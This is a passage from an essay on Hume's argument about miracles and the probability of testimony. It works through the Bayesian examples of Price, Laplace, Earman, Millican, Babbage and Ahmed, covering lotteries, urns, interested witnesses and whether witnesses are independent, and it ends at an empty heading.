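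How reliable a witness must be depends on these figures. A report needs a likelihood ratio of about a million to bring an exception in the next case up to even odds for a hearer who started with Bayes's prior, and about 10 billion for one who gave a strict law a 1% chance, even though both have observed the same cases. Uniform experience can make a law extremely probable for someone who gave it some chance at the start, but it never makes the law certain, and it doesn't by itself determine how improbable an exception is.

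All of these calculations assume that the next trial is like the previous ones, and the prince didn't know whether it was. Suppose he has seen water on 10,000 occasions, always liquid. The rule then gives a probability of 1 in 10,002 that the next water he sees will be solid, which is reasonable if he is walking towards another river in India. It is reasonable for a Dutch canal in January only if cold makes no difference. Say he is 99% sure that it makes none. If he is wrong about that, he has no relevant observations at all, and for n = 0 the rule gives ice a probability of 1/2. His overall probability for ice is

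0.99 × 1/10,002 + 0.01 × 1/2

or about 0.51%. If he had seen a billion warm rivers, it would be 0.50%. More warm rivers can't reduce his 1% doubt about cold, because they would have been liquid whether or not cold matters. The figure of 1/2 is generous, as cold might have done any number of other things to water. With 1 in 50 in its place he would give ice about 0.03%, and no number of warm rivers could bring that below 0.02%.

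A Christian can make the same calculation with God's intentions in place of the cold. Hume's critics were right that however many ordinary people have died and stayed dead, their deaths do little to show what would happen if God wanted to raise someone. But the result depends on the number she uses in place of the prince's 1%, and she still has to justify it. The prince had felt some days turn cooler than others and could have noticed what cooling does to metal and oil. People can also recognize cold without seeing water freeze, so a merchant could carry a jar of water north and see whether it froze. It is much harder to recognize when God intends to raise the dead, except by the resurrection itself. The two runs of experience were equally uniform, so Hume can treat the two reports differently only because the prince had better grounds for expecting an exception.

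### Looking for exceptions

Earman's most serious charge is that Hume's rule would stop scientific inquiry. If uniform experience made a law certain, there would be no point in looking for an exception. A prince who was certain that water never hardens would be right to spend nothing on sending an envoy to Holland. If he gave ice a probability of 0.5%, he should send one whenever finding ice would be worth more than 200 times the fare.

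Hume can't have wanted this result, since he allows that strong enough testimony should persuade the prince. He must then accept, as Earman argued, that a miracle differs from a marvel only in degree. Langtry reaches a similar view from the essay's wording. On his reading, Hume defines a miracle more fully but reasons about it as the limiting case of the marvellous, an event with uniform experience against it.

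The physicists who look for proton decay, Earman's example, don't follow Hume's rule, but they do take past observations into account. With each year that passes without a decay, they learn that decay, if it happens, must be rarer than they had known. They keep looking partly because some theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons decay. These theories give them a reason to take the exception seriously that they couldn't get from counting stable protons, just as metal and coconut oil could have given the prince one.

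Langtry adds that scientists don't dismiss a colleague's strange result as error, fraud or delusion just because past experience strongly supports the old theory. This is a little generous to scientists, who often suspect the instrument first, with good reason. But they usually check it, and Hume's rule would give them no reason to check.

Langtry rejects a reply that a Humean might make, that scientists give up a well-supported theory only after others have repeated the result that contradicts it. In astronomy, he says, scientists may accept an observation as grounds for abandoning a theory even though nobody repeats it for decades. He also imagines the sudden collapse of a star that is the only one of its type that will ever exist. No one could observe such a collapse again. Astronomers born later would have only the records of the people who were watching, and they would have to judge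 how likely those records would be if the star had never collapsed.

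## When a report of an improbable event is credible

Richard Price thought Hume had overlooked something obvious. He argues in the last of his *Four Dissertations* (1767), which Earman reprints from its second edition, that almost everything people learn from one another was extremely improbable before they heard it. His best example is a lottery. The odds against any particular result are enormous, yet "the most common testimony" is enough to convince everyone. Newspapers print false reports far more often than any given ticket wins. If Hume is right that we should always reject the less probable alternative, nobody should ever believe the published result, and Price asks what people would think of someone who reasoned that way.

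### Price's lottery

Price doesn't work through the example, but suppose the lottery has 10,000 tickets and one winner, and the local paper prints the right number 99% of the time. When it is wrong, each of the 9,999 wrong numbers is equally likely to appear. A woman who holds ticket 4,271 reads that it has won. Her prior probability of winning was 1 in 10,000, and the paper is wrong 1 time in 100, so a mistake seems a hundred times more probable than a win. Hume's maxim therefore seems to imply that she shouldn't believe the report.

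But over a million draws, her ticket would win 100 times and the paper would correctly say so 99 times. It would lose the other 999,900 draws, and the paper would misreport 9,999 of those. Since these mistakes are spread evenly over 9,999 wrong numbers, only one of them would name ticket 4,271. So she has one of 100 reports that her ticket won, and 99 of them are true. In probabilities:

true report of ticket 4,271: 1/10,000 × 0.99 = 0.000099

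false report of ticket 4,271: 9,999/10,000 × 0.01 × 1/9,999 = 0.000001

She should be 99% confident that she has won. A reader who rejected such reports because mistakes are more common than wins would reject every result the paper printed and be wrong 99% of the time.

He wrongly compares the probability that she won with the probability that the paper made any mistake. Nearly all of the paper's mistakes name someone else's ticket. The only mistake that could have produced the report she is reading is one that falsely names hers, and that is much rarer than a win. The paper is nearly a million times as likely to name her ticket if the ticket won as if it lost, so a routine notice is very strong evidence even if the clerk is careless.

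*Weighing Up Hume on Miracles* (Millican, 2025) describes a man in Oxford who introduces himself as Amyas Merivale. People give false names more often than 1 time in 150,000 (roughly the city's population), and the chance that a random person has this name is much smaller than that. But a man who wanted to hide his real name would be even less likely to come up with "Amyas Merivale". "John Smith" is more probable both as a real name and as an alias.

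Millican also adapts an example of Campbell's, in which a newspaper announces that a comet will be visible that night near two named stars. He puts the prior probability of that exact sighting at less than 1 in a trillion and the paper's error rate at perhaps 1 in 1,000, yet he thinks readers are right to believe the report. Much of the improbability comes from the details, which make a false report of this comet less probable too, because a reporter inventing one would have had to pick the same night and the same two stars. If reporters who invented comets didn't favour particular stars, the details would lower both probabilities by the same factor, and the reader would only have to judge whether newspapers report real comets more often than they make them up.

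### Laplace's urn

Price drew too general a lesson from the lottery. He claimed that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". Price says that if a witness has no motive to deceive and his senses mislead him one time in ten, the odds are 9 to 1 that his report is true, however improbable the event, as long as he could perceive it as well as a more probable one. In his example, a person takes a ball from a heap in the dark and reports that it is black. Price thinks the report deserves the same odds whether 33, 10 or only 1 of the 100 balls are black.

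This is wrong if the witness mistakes the colour of one ball in ten, whichever colour it is. With 33 black balls in 100, his report of black is 82% likely to be true. With 10 it is 50% likely, because in every 100 draws he correctly reports 9 black balls and mistakes 9 white ones for black. With a single black ball it is only 8% likely.

Laplace worked out the difference between the two kinds of case in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), whose chapter on testimony Earman also reprints. He first imagines an urn containing a thousand numbers. A witness who deceives one time in ten announces that number 79 was drawn. If he has no reason to prefer one false number to another, the report is 90% likely to be true, as Price would have said. Laplace then replaces the numbers with 999 black balls and one white one. The same witness announces the white ball, which was as likely to be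 drawn as number 79, but this report has only a 1 in 112 chance of being true.

In 10,000 draws the white ball comes out 10 times, and the witness reports it 9 times. A black ball comes out 9,990 times, and he lies about 999 of those, always reporting white because he has no other colour to name. The witness who lies about numbers has 999 wrong ones to choose from, so he picks 79 in only one lie out of 999. Both men are wrong one time in ten, but an announcement of 79 is about 9,000 times as likely when 79 was drawn as when it wasn't, while an announcement of white is only 9 times as likely when white was drawn as when it wasn't.

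If one of N balls is white and the rest are black, the witness's report of white has a 9/(N + 8) chance of being true. That is 90% when N is 2 and falls as black balls are added, to about 1 in 111,000 when N is a million. In the lottery, adding tickets doesn't change the chance that the report is true. Each new ticket makes number 79 less likely to win, but it also makes a lying witness less likely to name 79, because there is one more false number to choose from.

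Two reports of the same draw can differ greatly in credibility. Suppose a man holds ticket 79 in Laplace's lottery and phones a friend who was there. If the friend doesn't know which ticket he holds and reads out "79", the man should be 90% confident that he has won. If instead he asks "Did 79 win?" and the friend, who answers such questions wrongly one time in ten, says yes, he should put his chance of having won at only 1 in 112.

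Price went wrong partly because "right nine times in ten" can mean either that the witness gives a correct report on nine occasions out of ten or that nine in ten of his reports of this kind are true. Millican thinks Price starts with the first meaning and shifts to the second. In another of Price's examples, a newspaper reports nine uncommon facts, such as a man reaching his hundredth year or a woman giving birth to triplets, and is right about six. Here Price uses the second meaning, counting how many of the paper's reports of uncommon facts were true. He can fairly give the next such report odds of 2 to 1, because the paper's record already reflects how uncommon such facts are. But he can't give the same odds to a report of a fact a million times rarer than any in that record.

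Price's example of a die is ambiguous in the same way. A witness who is wrong as often as right reports that a particular side came up twice in two throws. Price says the report makes the chance even, though the odds against the event were 35 to 1 beforehand. That is correct if the witness tries to name the results of both throws and his errors fall evenly on the other 35 possible results. A witness who tosses a coin to decide whether to say "yes, it came up twice" is also wrong half the time, but his "yes" leaves the odds against it at 35 to 1.

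Laplace also argues that splitting the report of a resurrection between two witnesses doesn't make it credible. Suppose one says he saw a man dead fifteen days ago, and another says he saw the same man alive yesterday. Neither sight is unusual on its own. Laplace compares this with two urns, one holding a million white balls and the other a million black ones. Someone moves a ball from one urn to the other, then draws a ball from the second. One witness says the first ball was white, and another says the second was. Each witness is right nine times in ten, and either report alone would be 90% credible. But both can be true only if the same white ball came out again from among a million black ones, and Laplace puts the probability that both are true at about 1 in 222,000. A hearer who would have believed either witness alone should therefore be almost certain that at least one is wrong.

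Neither of Laplace's models fits every miracle report. Earman gives the example of a man walking across a lake. If the only alternative is an empty lake, a witness who misreports what he sees can give only one false report, as with the white ball. But the witness might instead have seen a man held up by thin wires from a balloon, or something else, and each could lead to different false reports. Earman concludes that whether the event's improbability weakens the testimony depends on the details of the case.

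### Witnesses with an interest

The lottery result assumes that a false report is equally likely to name any of the wrong numbers. Laplace next supposes that the witness has staked money on number 79 and hopes that announcing it will raise his credit. When another number is drawn and he lies, he now names 79 one time in nine instead of one time in 999. The probability that 79 was drawn falls from 90% to 9/120, or 7.5%. His interest also makes him more likely to tell the truth if 79 is drawn, but even if he were certain to, the probability would rise only to 10/121, about 8%.

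Even a much weaker preference for 79 would ruin his testimony. Once he names 79 in one lie out of 111, his report is no more likely to be true than false. A hearer who knew that the man lied one time in ten, but not which lies he favoured, couldn't tell whether to believe him.

Price had noticed this. He says people would at once believe that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery but would hesitate if they heard it was number 1, although the two are equally improbable. Few people would believe a man who said he passed the draw and heard his own age, the day of the month and the year called out together. If he just repeated the numbers and his hearers spotted the coincidence themselves, they would have no special reason to doubt him. Price also imagines a group of people who have bet on a certain number. They would doubt a man who knew about the bet and reported that the number had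 come up, even if he had no money on it. They would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet, because he would probably have no reason to name that number unless it had been drawn.

Price explains all this by the temptation to deceive with surprising stories, which attract attention and cause wonder. In his view, an event's improbability counts against a report only indirectly, when it gives the hearer reason to suspect the reporter. This is true of number 1, but it doesn't explain Laplace's urn, where the witness errs no more often when the white ball is one in a thousand than when it is one in two.

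Laplace used the interested witness against Blaise Pascal's argument for religious belief, which the mathematician John Craig had put into mathematical form. Witnesses say that God has promised an infinity of happy lives to those who do what he asks. Pascal's argument is that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth any finite sacrifice, however weak the witnesses' evidence. Laplace compared them to a man who announces that the highest number in an urn has been drawn and who has a strong interest in saying so. If the urn holds N numbers, and the man lies one time in ten and names the highest number in half his lies, the probability that he is telling the truth is below 1/(1 + N/20). With a million numbers, that is less than 1 in 50,000.

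Suppose the number on the ball stands for the number of happy lives the witness promises. The bigger the promise, the less credible it is, and the number of lives multiplied by the probability that the promise is true never exceeds 20. Laplace says the infinity has disappeared from the calculation. But he got this result partly by assuming that every number in the urn was equally probable, which gives a very large promise a very small prior probability. Pascal could reply that he need not treat God's generosity as a random draw.

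### The condition for belief

The same comparison decides all these cases. Write H for the event and R for the report, as before, and say that a report is credible if it makes the event more probable than not, so that the posterior odds are above 1. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the hearer should therefore believe the report when

P(R | H) × P(H) > P(R | not-H) × P(not-H)

The left side is the chance, before anyone spoke, that the event would happen and the witness would report it. The right side is the chance that it wouldn't happen and he would report it anyway. A hearer who wants to be 95% sure, because a mistake would have serious consequences, needs the left side to be at least 19 times the right.

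| Report | Chance of a true report | Chance of a false positive report | Probability that the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 4,271 of 10,000, paper right 99% of the time | 0.000099 | 0.000001 | 99% |
| Number 79 of 1,000, no interest | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 90% |
| Number 79 of 1,000, interest in naming 79 | 0.0009 | 0.0111 | 7.5% |
| White ball, one of 2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 90% |
| White ball, one of 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0999 | 0.9% |

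In three of these rows, the event has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the witness reports it nine times in ten when it happens, so the chance of a true report is the same. The rows differ only in how often the witness would report this event falsely. As that rate rises, the posterior falls from 90% to below 1%.

The condition also shows what was right in the Roman saying that Hume quoted, about a story too incredible to believe even from Cato. If a witness answers yes-or-no questions wrongly one time in ten, his yes makes an event with a prior probability of 1 in 10 only as likely as not. The same is true of a witness who is wrong one time in a million and an event with a prior of 1 in a million. Earman concludes that for any witness who might lie or be mistaken in this way, some event is improbable enough that his word shouldn't make it more probable than not. But any event with a prior above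 zero could be made credible by a witness with a low enough rate of false reports, though there may be no such witness.

The credibility of a report of an improbable event depends much more on how often the witness reports things that didn't happen than on how often she misses things that did. Earman imagines a religious enthusiast who is honest but easily fooled. She would hardly fail to notice a man who really walked on water in front of her, and she would tell everyone, so the chance of a true report is almost as high as the prior probability of the event. But if that prior were 1 in 100 billion billion, Earman's illustrative figure, her report would be more likely true than false only if the chance of her being fooled into seeing such a thing were even smaller. A hearer can infer almost nothing about how often she is fooled from how rarely she misses real events.

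### What Hume's maxim compares

Hume said that testimony can't establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be "more miraculous" than the event. Campbell pointed out that "miraculous" here can only mean improbable. That still leaves open which two probabilities the hearer should compare, and philosophers have proposed at least five answers.

On the reading Earman thinks best, Price compares the event's prior probability with the probability that the report is false once the hearer has received it. On this reading the maxim is wrong. If ten in eleven reports of a certain kind are true, the chance that the next one is false is 1 in 11. That is far greater than a prior of one in a million, so under the maxim the hearer should not believe in the event, even though the odds are now 10 to 1 in its favour. The maxim gives the wrong answer about the woman's ticket for the same reason.

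Donald Gillies and Jordan Howard Sobel, writing separately in 1991, compared an event's prior probability with the chance that the event wouldn't happen but the witness would report it anyway. For the ticket, these are 0.0001 and 0.000001, so the reader may believe the paper. Every credible report passes this test, but so do some that aren't credible. Suppose an event has a prior of 0.001, a witness would report it only half the time it happened, and the chance of a false report of it is 0.0008. The report passes because 0.0008 is less than 0.001, but the chance of a true report is only 0.0005, so the event is only 38% probable given the report. Earman objects that Hume meant his test to be enough for belief, because Hume wrote that a witness could command belief "then, and not till then".

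In 1996 Sobel replaced the prior with the chance that the event would happen and the witness would report it. This makes the maxim identical to the condition for belief. Earman accepts the result but finds it implausible that Hume meant this by the probability of the event. He reads the maxim as only the truism that Campbell had mocked.

Millican instead takes Hume to be comparing the event's prior probability with the witness's general rate of error. This method works when there is only one way to be wrong. In one of Millican's examples, a genetic condition affects one person in a million and a test gives the correct result 99.9% of the time. A positive result has only about a 1 in 1,002 chance of being right, but it would be credible if the condition affected more than 1 person in 1,000, the test's error rate.

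The method fails when a report can be wrong in more than one way. Millican shows this with a daily draw that has four possible outcomes. A is the most common, and B, C and D are each 100 times rarer than the one before. A newspaper reports the correct outcome 97% of the time and each of the three wrong outcomes 1% of the time. The table shows what to expect from 101,010,100 draws.

| Outcome reported | Times it happens | True reports | False reports | Probability that the report is true |
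|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000,000 | 97,000,000 | 10,101 | 99.99% |
| B | 1,000,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,101 | 49.24% |
| C | 10,000 | 9,700 | 1,010,001 | 0.95% |
| D | 100 | 97 | 1,010,100 | under 0.01% |

Price would give every one of these reports a probability of 97%, which is far too high for B, C and D. Hume was right that reports of rarer outcomes deserve less belief, but his maxim sets the limit too high. Under it, a report is credible only if the outcome's prior is above 3%, the paper's error rate. Yet a report of B is almost credible with a prior of only 1%. A report of D would come as close only if the error rate fell to 0.0003%, again about three times D's prior. Hume's limit is too strict by a factor of three because only a third of the paper's errors on any day can produce a given false report. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, it is too strict by a factor of 999.

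The fact that some ticket has to win doesn't let the hearer ignore the prior and rely on the paper's general accuracy, so it doesn't rescue Hume. Millican points out that ignoring the prior gives the right answer in a lottery, where all the tickets are equally probable. But some outcome also has to happen in the four-outcome draw, and there a reader who ignored the priors would be 97% sure of D on a day when he should be almost certain it hadn't come up.

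### Millican's revised maxim

Millican therefore replaces the witness's general error rate with the chance of this particular false report. Under his revised maxim, testimony can make an improbable event more probable than not only if a false report of that event, given that it doesn't happen, would be less probable than the event itself. The report that the woman's ticket won meets this condition, because the newspaper would name her ticket by mistake in about one in a million draws that it lost, well below the ticket's 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. The report of the white ball among 1,000 fails, because the witness falsely reports white on one black draw in ten.

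In Millican's proof, let m be the prior probability of the event, T the chance that the witness reports it if it happens, and F the chance that he reports it if it doesn't. By the condition for belief, the report is credible only if (1 − m)F is less than mT. Millican assumes that T is less than 1 − m, meaning that the event's probability is less than the chance that the witness would fail to report it if it happened. Then TF is less than (1 − m)F, and therefore less than mT. Dividing by T shows that F must be less than m.

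The assumption matters very little for rare events. If a witness were certain to report an event with a prior of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a false report could be as high as 1 in 999, so the maxim would be off only by the difference between those two figures. Earman had considered the same inequality as an alternative version of Price's reading. He rejected it because it isn't strictly necessary for belief, but noted that it comes close to being so when the event is very improbable.

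The revised maxim rules out many reports, but a report that satisfies it isn't necessarily credible. Suppose the witness who mentions an event only half the time when it happens has a 0.0008 chance of making a false report, and the event's prior probability is 0.001. His report satisfies the maxim, but the event still probably didn't happen. A hearer also has to consider how likely the witness was to report the event if it happened.

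Millican suspects that Hume misremembered his own maxim as something like the revised version. This would explain why Hume never answered the examples with which Campbell and Price had shown the original to be wrong. Millican also suggests that Hume may have drifted into thinking of the maxim as Earman does, as too obvious to deny. Both explanations are guesses, as Millican says of the first.

### Extraordinary claims

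Hume's defenders often draw a simpler lesson from him, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Earman calls this a platitude, and Annet had already stated it. It is correct if "extraordinary claim" means a claim with a very low prior probability and "extraordinary evidence" means evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. But a report with a very high likelihood ratio can look ordinary, like the line in the newspaper about ticket 4,271.

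A claim can also sound extraordinary without being especially improbable. Laplace says nobody would believe a man who claimed to have thrown a hundred dice and seen them all land on the same face. Yet if the man had read out a hundred mixed results, die by die, that exact list would have been six times as improbable, and people would have had little reason to doubt him. A liar might well choose to report matching dice, but he would be extremely unlikely to choose that particular list. Laplace adds that if we saw the hundred matching dice ourselves, we should accept the result, however improbable, once we had examined the circumstances and asked others to look.

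Annet also wrote that the more momentous a matter is, the plainer the evidence should be. A mistaken belief about an important event can do more harm, so a hearer may reasonably want to be 99% sure before acting on a report of one, even though an event's importance doesn't make it less probable. People may also have a motive to invent an important event, which is a separate reason for caution.

Millican sides with Hume on the importance of base rates, or how often events of a given kind happen, and the urn and the four-outcome draw show that Price was wrong about this. But Hume can't apply a single discount to every report of an equally improbable event. Number 79 and the white ball had the same prior probability and the same witness, yet the report of number 79 was a hundred times as credible as the report of the white ball.

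To judge a report of a miracle, then, the hearer needs to know how likely people are to tell this kind of story when it is false. Millican says this shifts the question from general rules about evidence to psychology, which Hume took up only in Part 2 of his essay. If people invented stories at random, they would hardly ever invent a resurrection, so a report of one would be much stronger evidence than the general frequency of lying suggests. Hume's remarks about wonder and religious zeal are reasons to think that inventions aren't random, and that believers favor miracles as Laplace's gambler favors number 79.

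Price agreed that wonder tempts people to deceive. In the Apostles' defence, he said that they describe the miracles as plainly and artlessly as they describe the crucifixion or Peter's denial, and that there is almost as little reason to doubt their honesty about the miracles. But a plain style is good evidence only if people who invent or imagine miracles seldom write plainly, and Price doesn't try to show that. Even a perfectly honest witness can be mistaken about what he saw, as Price's man in the dark could be about the colour of a ball.

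## Agreeing witnesses and whether they are independent

Laplace's witness to the white ball was right nine times in ten, yet his report had less than a 1% chance of being true. If three more equally accurate people watched the draw and also said the ball was white, the probability would rise to about 87%. Defenders of miracles have often relied on the number of witnesses in this way. The mathematics supports them if the witnesses are independent, meaning that their reports are connected only through the event itself.

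### The calculation of 1699

An early attempt to calculate the value of a second witness appeared anonymously in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1699. The clergyman Edmund Gibson had sent it to Hans Sloane for publication. In *Letter 0601*, Gibson says a good mathematician had endorsed the work but didn't want to be named, and complains that a recent article in the journal gave too much advantage to "Deists and Atheists". The author was probably George Hooper, who became Bishop of Bath and Wells, though Earman puts a question mark after Hooper's name.

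Hooper, in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, imagines a man who hears that he is to receive £1,200. If he would pay up to a sixth of the money to insure himself against the report's being false, the report is worth £1,000 to him, or five sixths of certainty. A second reporter, just as credible, supplies five sixths of the missing £200. Only a thirty-sixth of the whole is still wanting, so the odds are 35 to 1. A third reporter makes them 215 to 1. In general, N reporters who each give an assurance of a together give

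1 − (1 − a)^N

Ten reporters who would each leave the man only half sure therefore give him 1,023 parts of certainty in 1,024.

The statistician Karl Pearson approved of this result and thought he could reach it more simply. He argued that the money fails to arrive only if every reporter is lying, which has probability (1 − a)^N. Earman replies that the same reasoning also supports the opposite result, because the chance that all N reporters are telling the truth would be a^N, which shrinks with every new witness. For two reporters who each have a five-sixths chance of telling the truth, Pearson's method gives 97% and the other gives 69%.

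Both methods treat each man's honesty as a separate chance, even after the two have agreed. Of 36 equally likely combinations, both men are right in 25, only one is right in 10, and both are wrong in 1. Hooper in effect counts the 10 mixed combinations as successes. But the men have told the same story, so one can't be right and the other wrong. Without the mixed combinations, the odds are 25 to 1 that both are right.

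Even 25 to 1 is correct only if the hearer thought the gift as likely as not before anyone spoke. If he had given it a 1 in 1,000 chance, a report that left him five-sixths sure must have been very strong evidence, and a second one like it would raise the odds to about 25,000 to 1. If he was already five-sixths sure, the first report didn't change his confidence, and a second one like it won't either. The formula gives 35 to 1 in all these cases because it leaves out what he believed beforehand.

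The formula works for N different stories if the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of another. A thousand unrelated rumours that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true give a 63% chance that at least one is. Miracle stories aren't unrelated, since they are all false if no supernatural power ever intervenes. Someone who admits that each miracle report is weak therefore can't simply rely on this calculation and the number of reports. Earman shows that testimony to different miracles can add up under certain conditions, but he considers this result much less powerful than the one for independent witnesses to a single event.

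### Babbage's theorem

Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers, used the single-event case against Hume in his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise*. Earman reprints the chapter from the second edition of 1838. Babbage accepted Hume's maxim but argued that enough witnesses could satisfy it. He imagined two strangers who are each right 99 times in 100. In 10,000 pairs of statements, they agree on the truth 9,801 times, disagree 198 times and agree on a falsehood once. Six such strangers would agree on a falsehood once in a trillion. Babbage put the odds against a resurrection at 200 billion to 1, so a false report from all six would be five times as improbable as the event.

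In a note, he also calculates the probability of the event after the reports. He uses the rule of succession, so that if m people have died without returning, the prior odds of a return are 1 to m + 1. Witnesses who tell ten truths for every falsehood each multiply the odds by 10, and n of them make the return more probable than not when

10^n > m + 1

If m is a trillion, thirteen witnesses are enough. On a stricter reading of Hume, the reports must end up less likely to be false than the miracle was to happen beforehand, and Babbage finds that this takes twenty-five witnesses. He concludes that enough independent witnesses can overcome any prior above zero, as long as each speaks the truth more often than not.

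Babbage asked more of his witnesses than he needed to. Earman writes p for the chance that a witness reports the event if it happened and q for the chance that he reports it if it didn't. For N equally good witnesses who all report it,

posterior odds = prior odds × (p/q)^N

so it is enough that p is greater than q. Take witnesses who report an event 90% of the time when it happens and 60% of the time when it doesn't. When nothing happens, they are wrong more often than right, but each report still multiplies the odds by 1.5, and 35 of them can overcome a prior of 1 in a million. Earman thinks Laplace overlooked this because he seems to have assumed that q is always 1 − p. If p equals q, a million witnesses leave the hearer where he started, and if p is less than q, each additional one makes the event less probable.

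When witnesses differ in quality, p/q must also not fall towards 1 too quickly. Suppose the first report doubles the odds, the second multiplies them by 1.5, the third by 1.25 and so on, with the excess over 1 halving each time. Then even infinitely many witnesses would together multiply the odds by less than 5.

The formula also requires the witnesses to be independent. On Earman's definition, they are independent if a hearer who already knew whether the event had happened would learn nothing from one witness's report about what the next will say. A hearer who doesn't know can still expect the second witness to agree with the first, because the first report has made the event more probable.

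### A small chance of a single source

Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in a million, and each witness independently reports it with probability 0.9 if it happened and 0.1 if it didn't. Each report multiplies the odds by 9. Seven agreeing witnesses multiply them by about 4.8 million, which brings the probability of the event to about 83%.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all seven are repeating one person, who is no more reliable than they are. The chance of hearing seven agreeing reports is then

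if the event happened: 0.95 × 0.9^7 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.499

if it did not: 0.95 × 0.1^7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0050001

The likelihood ratio is now about 100 instead of 4.8 million, and the probability of the event is 0.01%.

Suppose each of seven witnesses would report an event falsely 1 time in 10. If they are independent, all seven would do so only once in ten million times. But a 5% chance that they all rely on a single source, which is also wrong 1 time in 10, adds a 1 in 200 chance of hearing the story when nothing happened. More witnesses don't reduce this 1 in 200 chance. Since the chance of the reports if the event happened can't be more than 1, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 200. In general, if c is the chance that there is a single source and q is the chance that this source would report the event falsely, the ratio can't exceed 1/(cq), however many people repeat the story.

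| Agreeing witnesses | Event's probability if they are certainly independent | Event's probability with a 5% chance of a single source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009% | 0.0009% |
| 4 | 0.65% | 0.013% |
| 7 | 83% | 0.010% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 0.0075% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 0.0032% |

In the last column, each agreeing witness after the fourth makes the event less probable. An independent witness would miss a real event one time in ten, so a group of twenty would report it unanimously only 12% of the time. Twenty people repeating one source always agree, so perfect agreement in a large group is evidence of copying.

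Like the king of Siam, the hearer has to revise his opinion of both the event and the witnesses' independence. The king began 95% confident that the seven witnesses were independent. After hearing them agree on something so improbable, he should be about 99.99% confident that they weren't. Their agreement would make the event more probable than not only if he had initially put the chance that they shared a single source below about 1 in 260,000.

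People make the same mistake when they estimate other risks. An engineer may calculate that three cooling pumps in a nuclear reactor, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, will all fail on one day in a billion. If a flood that stops all three comes on one day in 100,000, the true risk is about 10,000 times as great. Repeated measurements can share an error too. Someone who weighs a parcel a hundred times on a faulty scale may get consistent readings that are all 50 grams too high.

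### How witnesses come to agree

Sometimes there are fewer witnesses than there seem to be. Paul wrote to the Corinthians that five hundred people had seen the risen Jesus. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) points out that this is one man's report that there were five hundred witnesses. The four Gospels aren't four independent reports either, because the later writers drew on earlier ones and on stories already in circulation.

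Witnesses who were there can also influence each other without meaning to. In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions, one person says that the man who ran from a jeweller's shop wore a clown mask. Another, who only glimpsed him, then becomes more inclined to say that she saw the mask too. Some people instead resist whatever the others say. The two tendencies would cancel out only if they balanced exactly, and a hearer can seldom tell which witnesses have which tendency.

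Witnesses who have never met may tell similar stories because they share an expectation. Many Americans say that aliens have abducted them, and they tell similar stories and draw similar pictures of their captors. Earman takes the similarity as evidence that television and other media have influenced them. He admits that one could keep witnesses away from each other and from such stories, but adds that one would still have to consider whether human beings are "hard wired" to have such experiences. Earman would be more impressed by a piece of a flying saucer than by hundreds of millions of witnesses.

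Babbage knew that his theorem covered only independent witnesses. He said he left collusion out of the calculation because nobody had yet collected enough facts about it for mathematicians to use. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, objects that the witnesses' independence doesn't help a hearer unless he knows about it. When the followers of a religion report a miracle in its favour, Millican thinks it will almost always be more reasonable to suspect collusion or a shared delusion than to believe them.

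Agreement about details is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. If two people both say that number 79 came up in a draw from a thousand numbers, they are very unlikely to have hit on the same false number separately, but one could easily have copied the other. A shared mistake is more revealing. A teacher who finds the same wrong answer to a long sum in two exercise books suspects copying, but she would learn very little from finding the same right answer.

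Agreement between witnesses is stronger evidence if they wrote down what they saw before they could talk to each other, or if they had opposing interests, so that one would gladly have exposed the other's lie. Disagreements about minor details also suggest independence, although careful conspirators might plan a few. A detective who separates witnesses as soon as she arrives stops them from talking further, but she can't undo an earlier conversation. A shared source is also less likely if the witnesses live in different countries, as they do in Hume's story of the eight days of darkness.

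### Witnesses in sealed cells

Arif Ahmed argues in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015) that even witnesses who have had no influence on each other lack the independence that Babbage's theorem needs. In the thought experiment that Philosophical Disquisitions quotes from his paper, a self-proclaimed prophet has forecast a miracle at a certain time on a large stage. Sensible, honest and sceptical witnesses who have never had any contact with one another watch from separate cells around the stage, unable to communicate. They write down what they see and leave. They all report that a man of about 150 pounds walked across a tank of water without support.

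The witnesses could not have colluded or copied one another here, but they could all have seen the same trick. Suppose the conjuror, who knows that nobody walked on water, reads their reports. When he reads in the first report that someone did, he learns that the trick was convincing, and he expects the next witness to have believed it too. The false reports are therefore not independent, even given that no miracle took place.

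A hearer who knows nothing about the trick faces the same difficulty. Suppose he gives a real walk on water a prior of 1 in a million, and a trick that looks perfect from every cell a prior of 1 in 1,000. Each report is equally likely in either case. A hundred reports persuade him that the witnesses saw something remarkable, but the trick remains a thousand times as probable as the walk, so the probability of the walk can't rise above about 0.1%. That is a thousand times its prior, but witnesses in another thousand cells wouldn't raise it further.

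This result depends on which explanation seems more probable at the start. Someone who began by thinking a miracle more probable than a perfect trick would end up believing in the miracle. Ahmed replies that Hume was arguing with people who are already at least slightly sceptical. He also thinks a religious believer should usually be that sceptical, since she accepts only a few of the many miracle stories people tell, and most of the others come from religions she rejects.

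Ahmed's argument applies to witnesses who all have the same kind of view. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests placing some of them above and below the tank and letting others help to build the stage. Suppose the probability that a man under the tank reports seeing no support is 9 in 10 if there is none, but only 1 in 10,000 if there is a trick. His report would make the walk about nine times as probable as the trick, which the reports of the hundred people in the cells couldn't do. The hearer would still have to consider tricks designed to fool the man under the tank, but one witness who could have caught the conjuror is better evidence than any number who couldn't. Similarly, a second laboratory that confirms a DNA match adds nothing to the case against a suspect who has an innocent explanation for his DNA being at the crime scene.

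### Stories handed down

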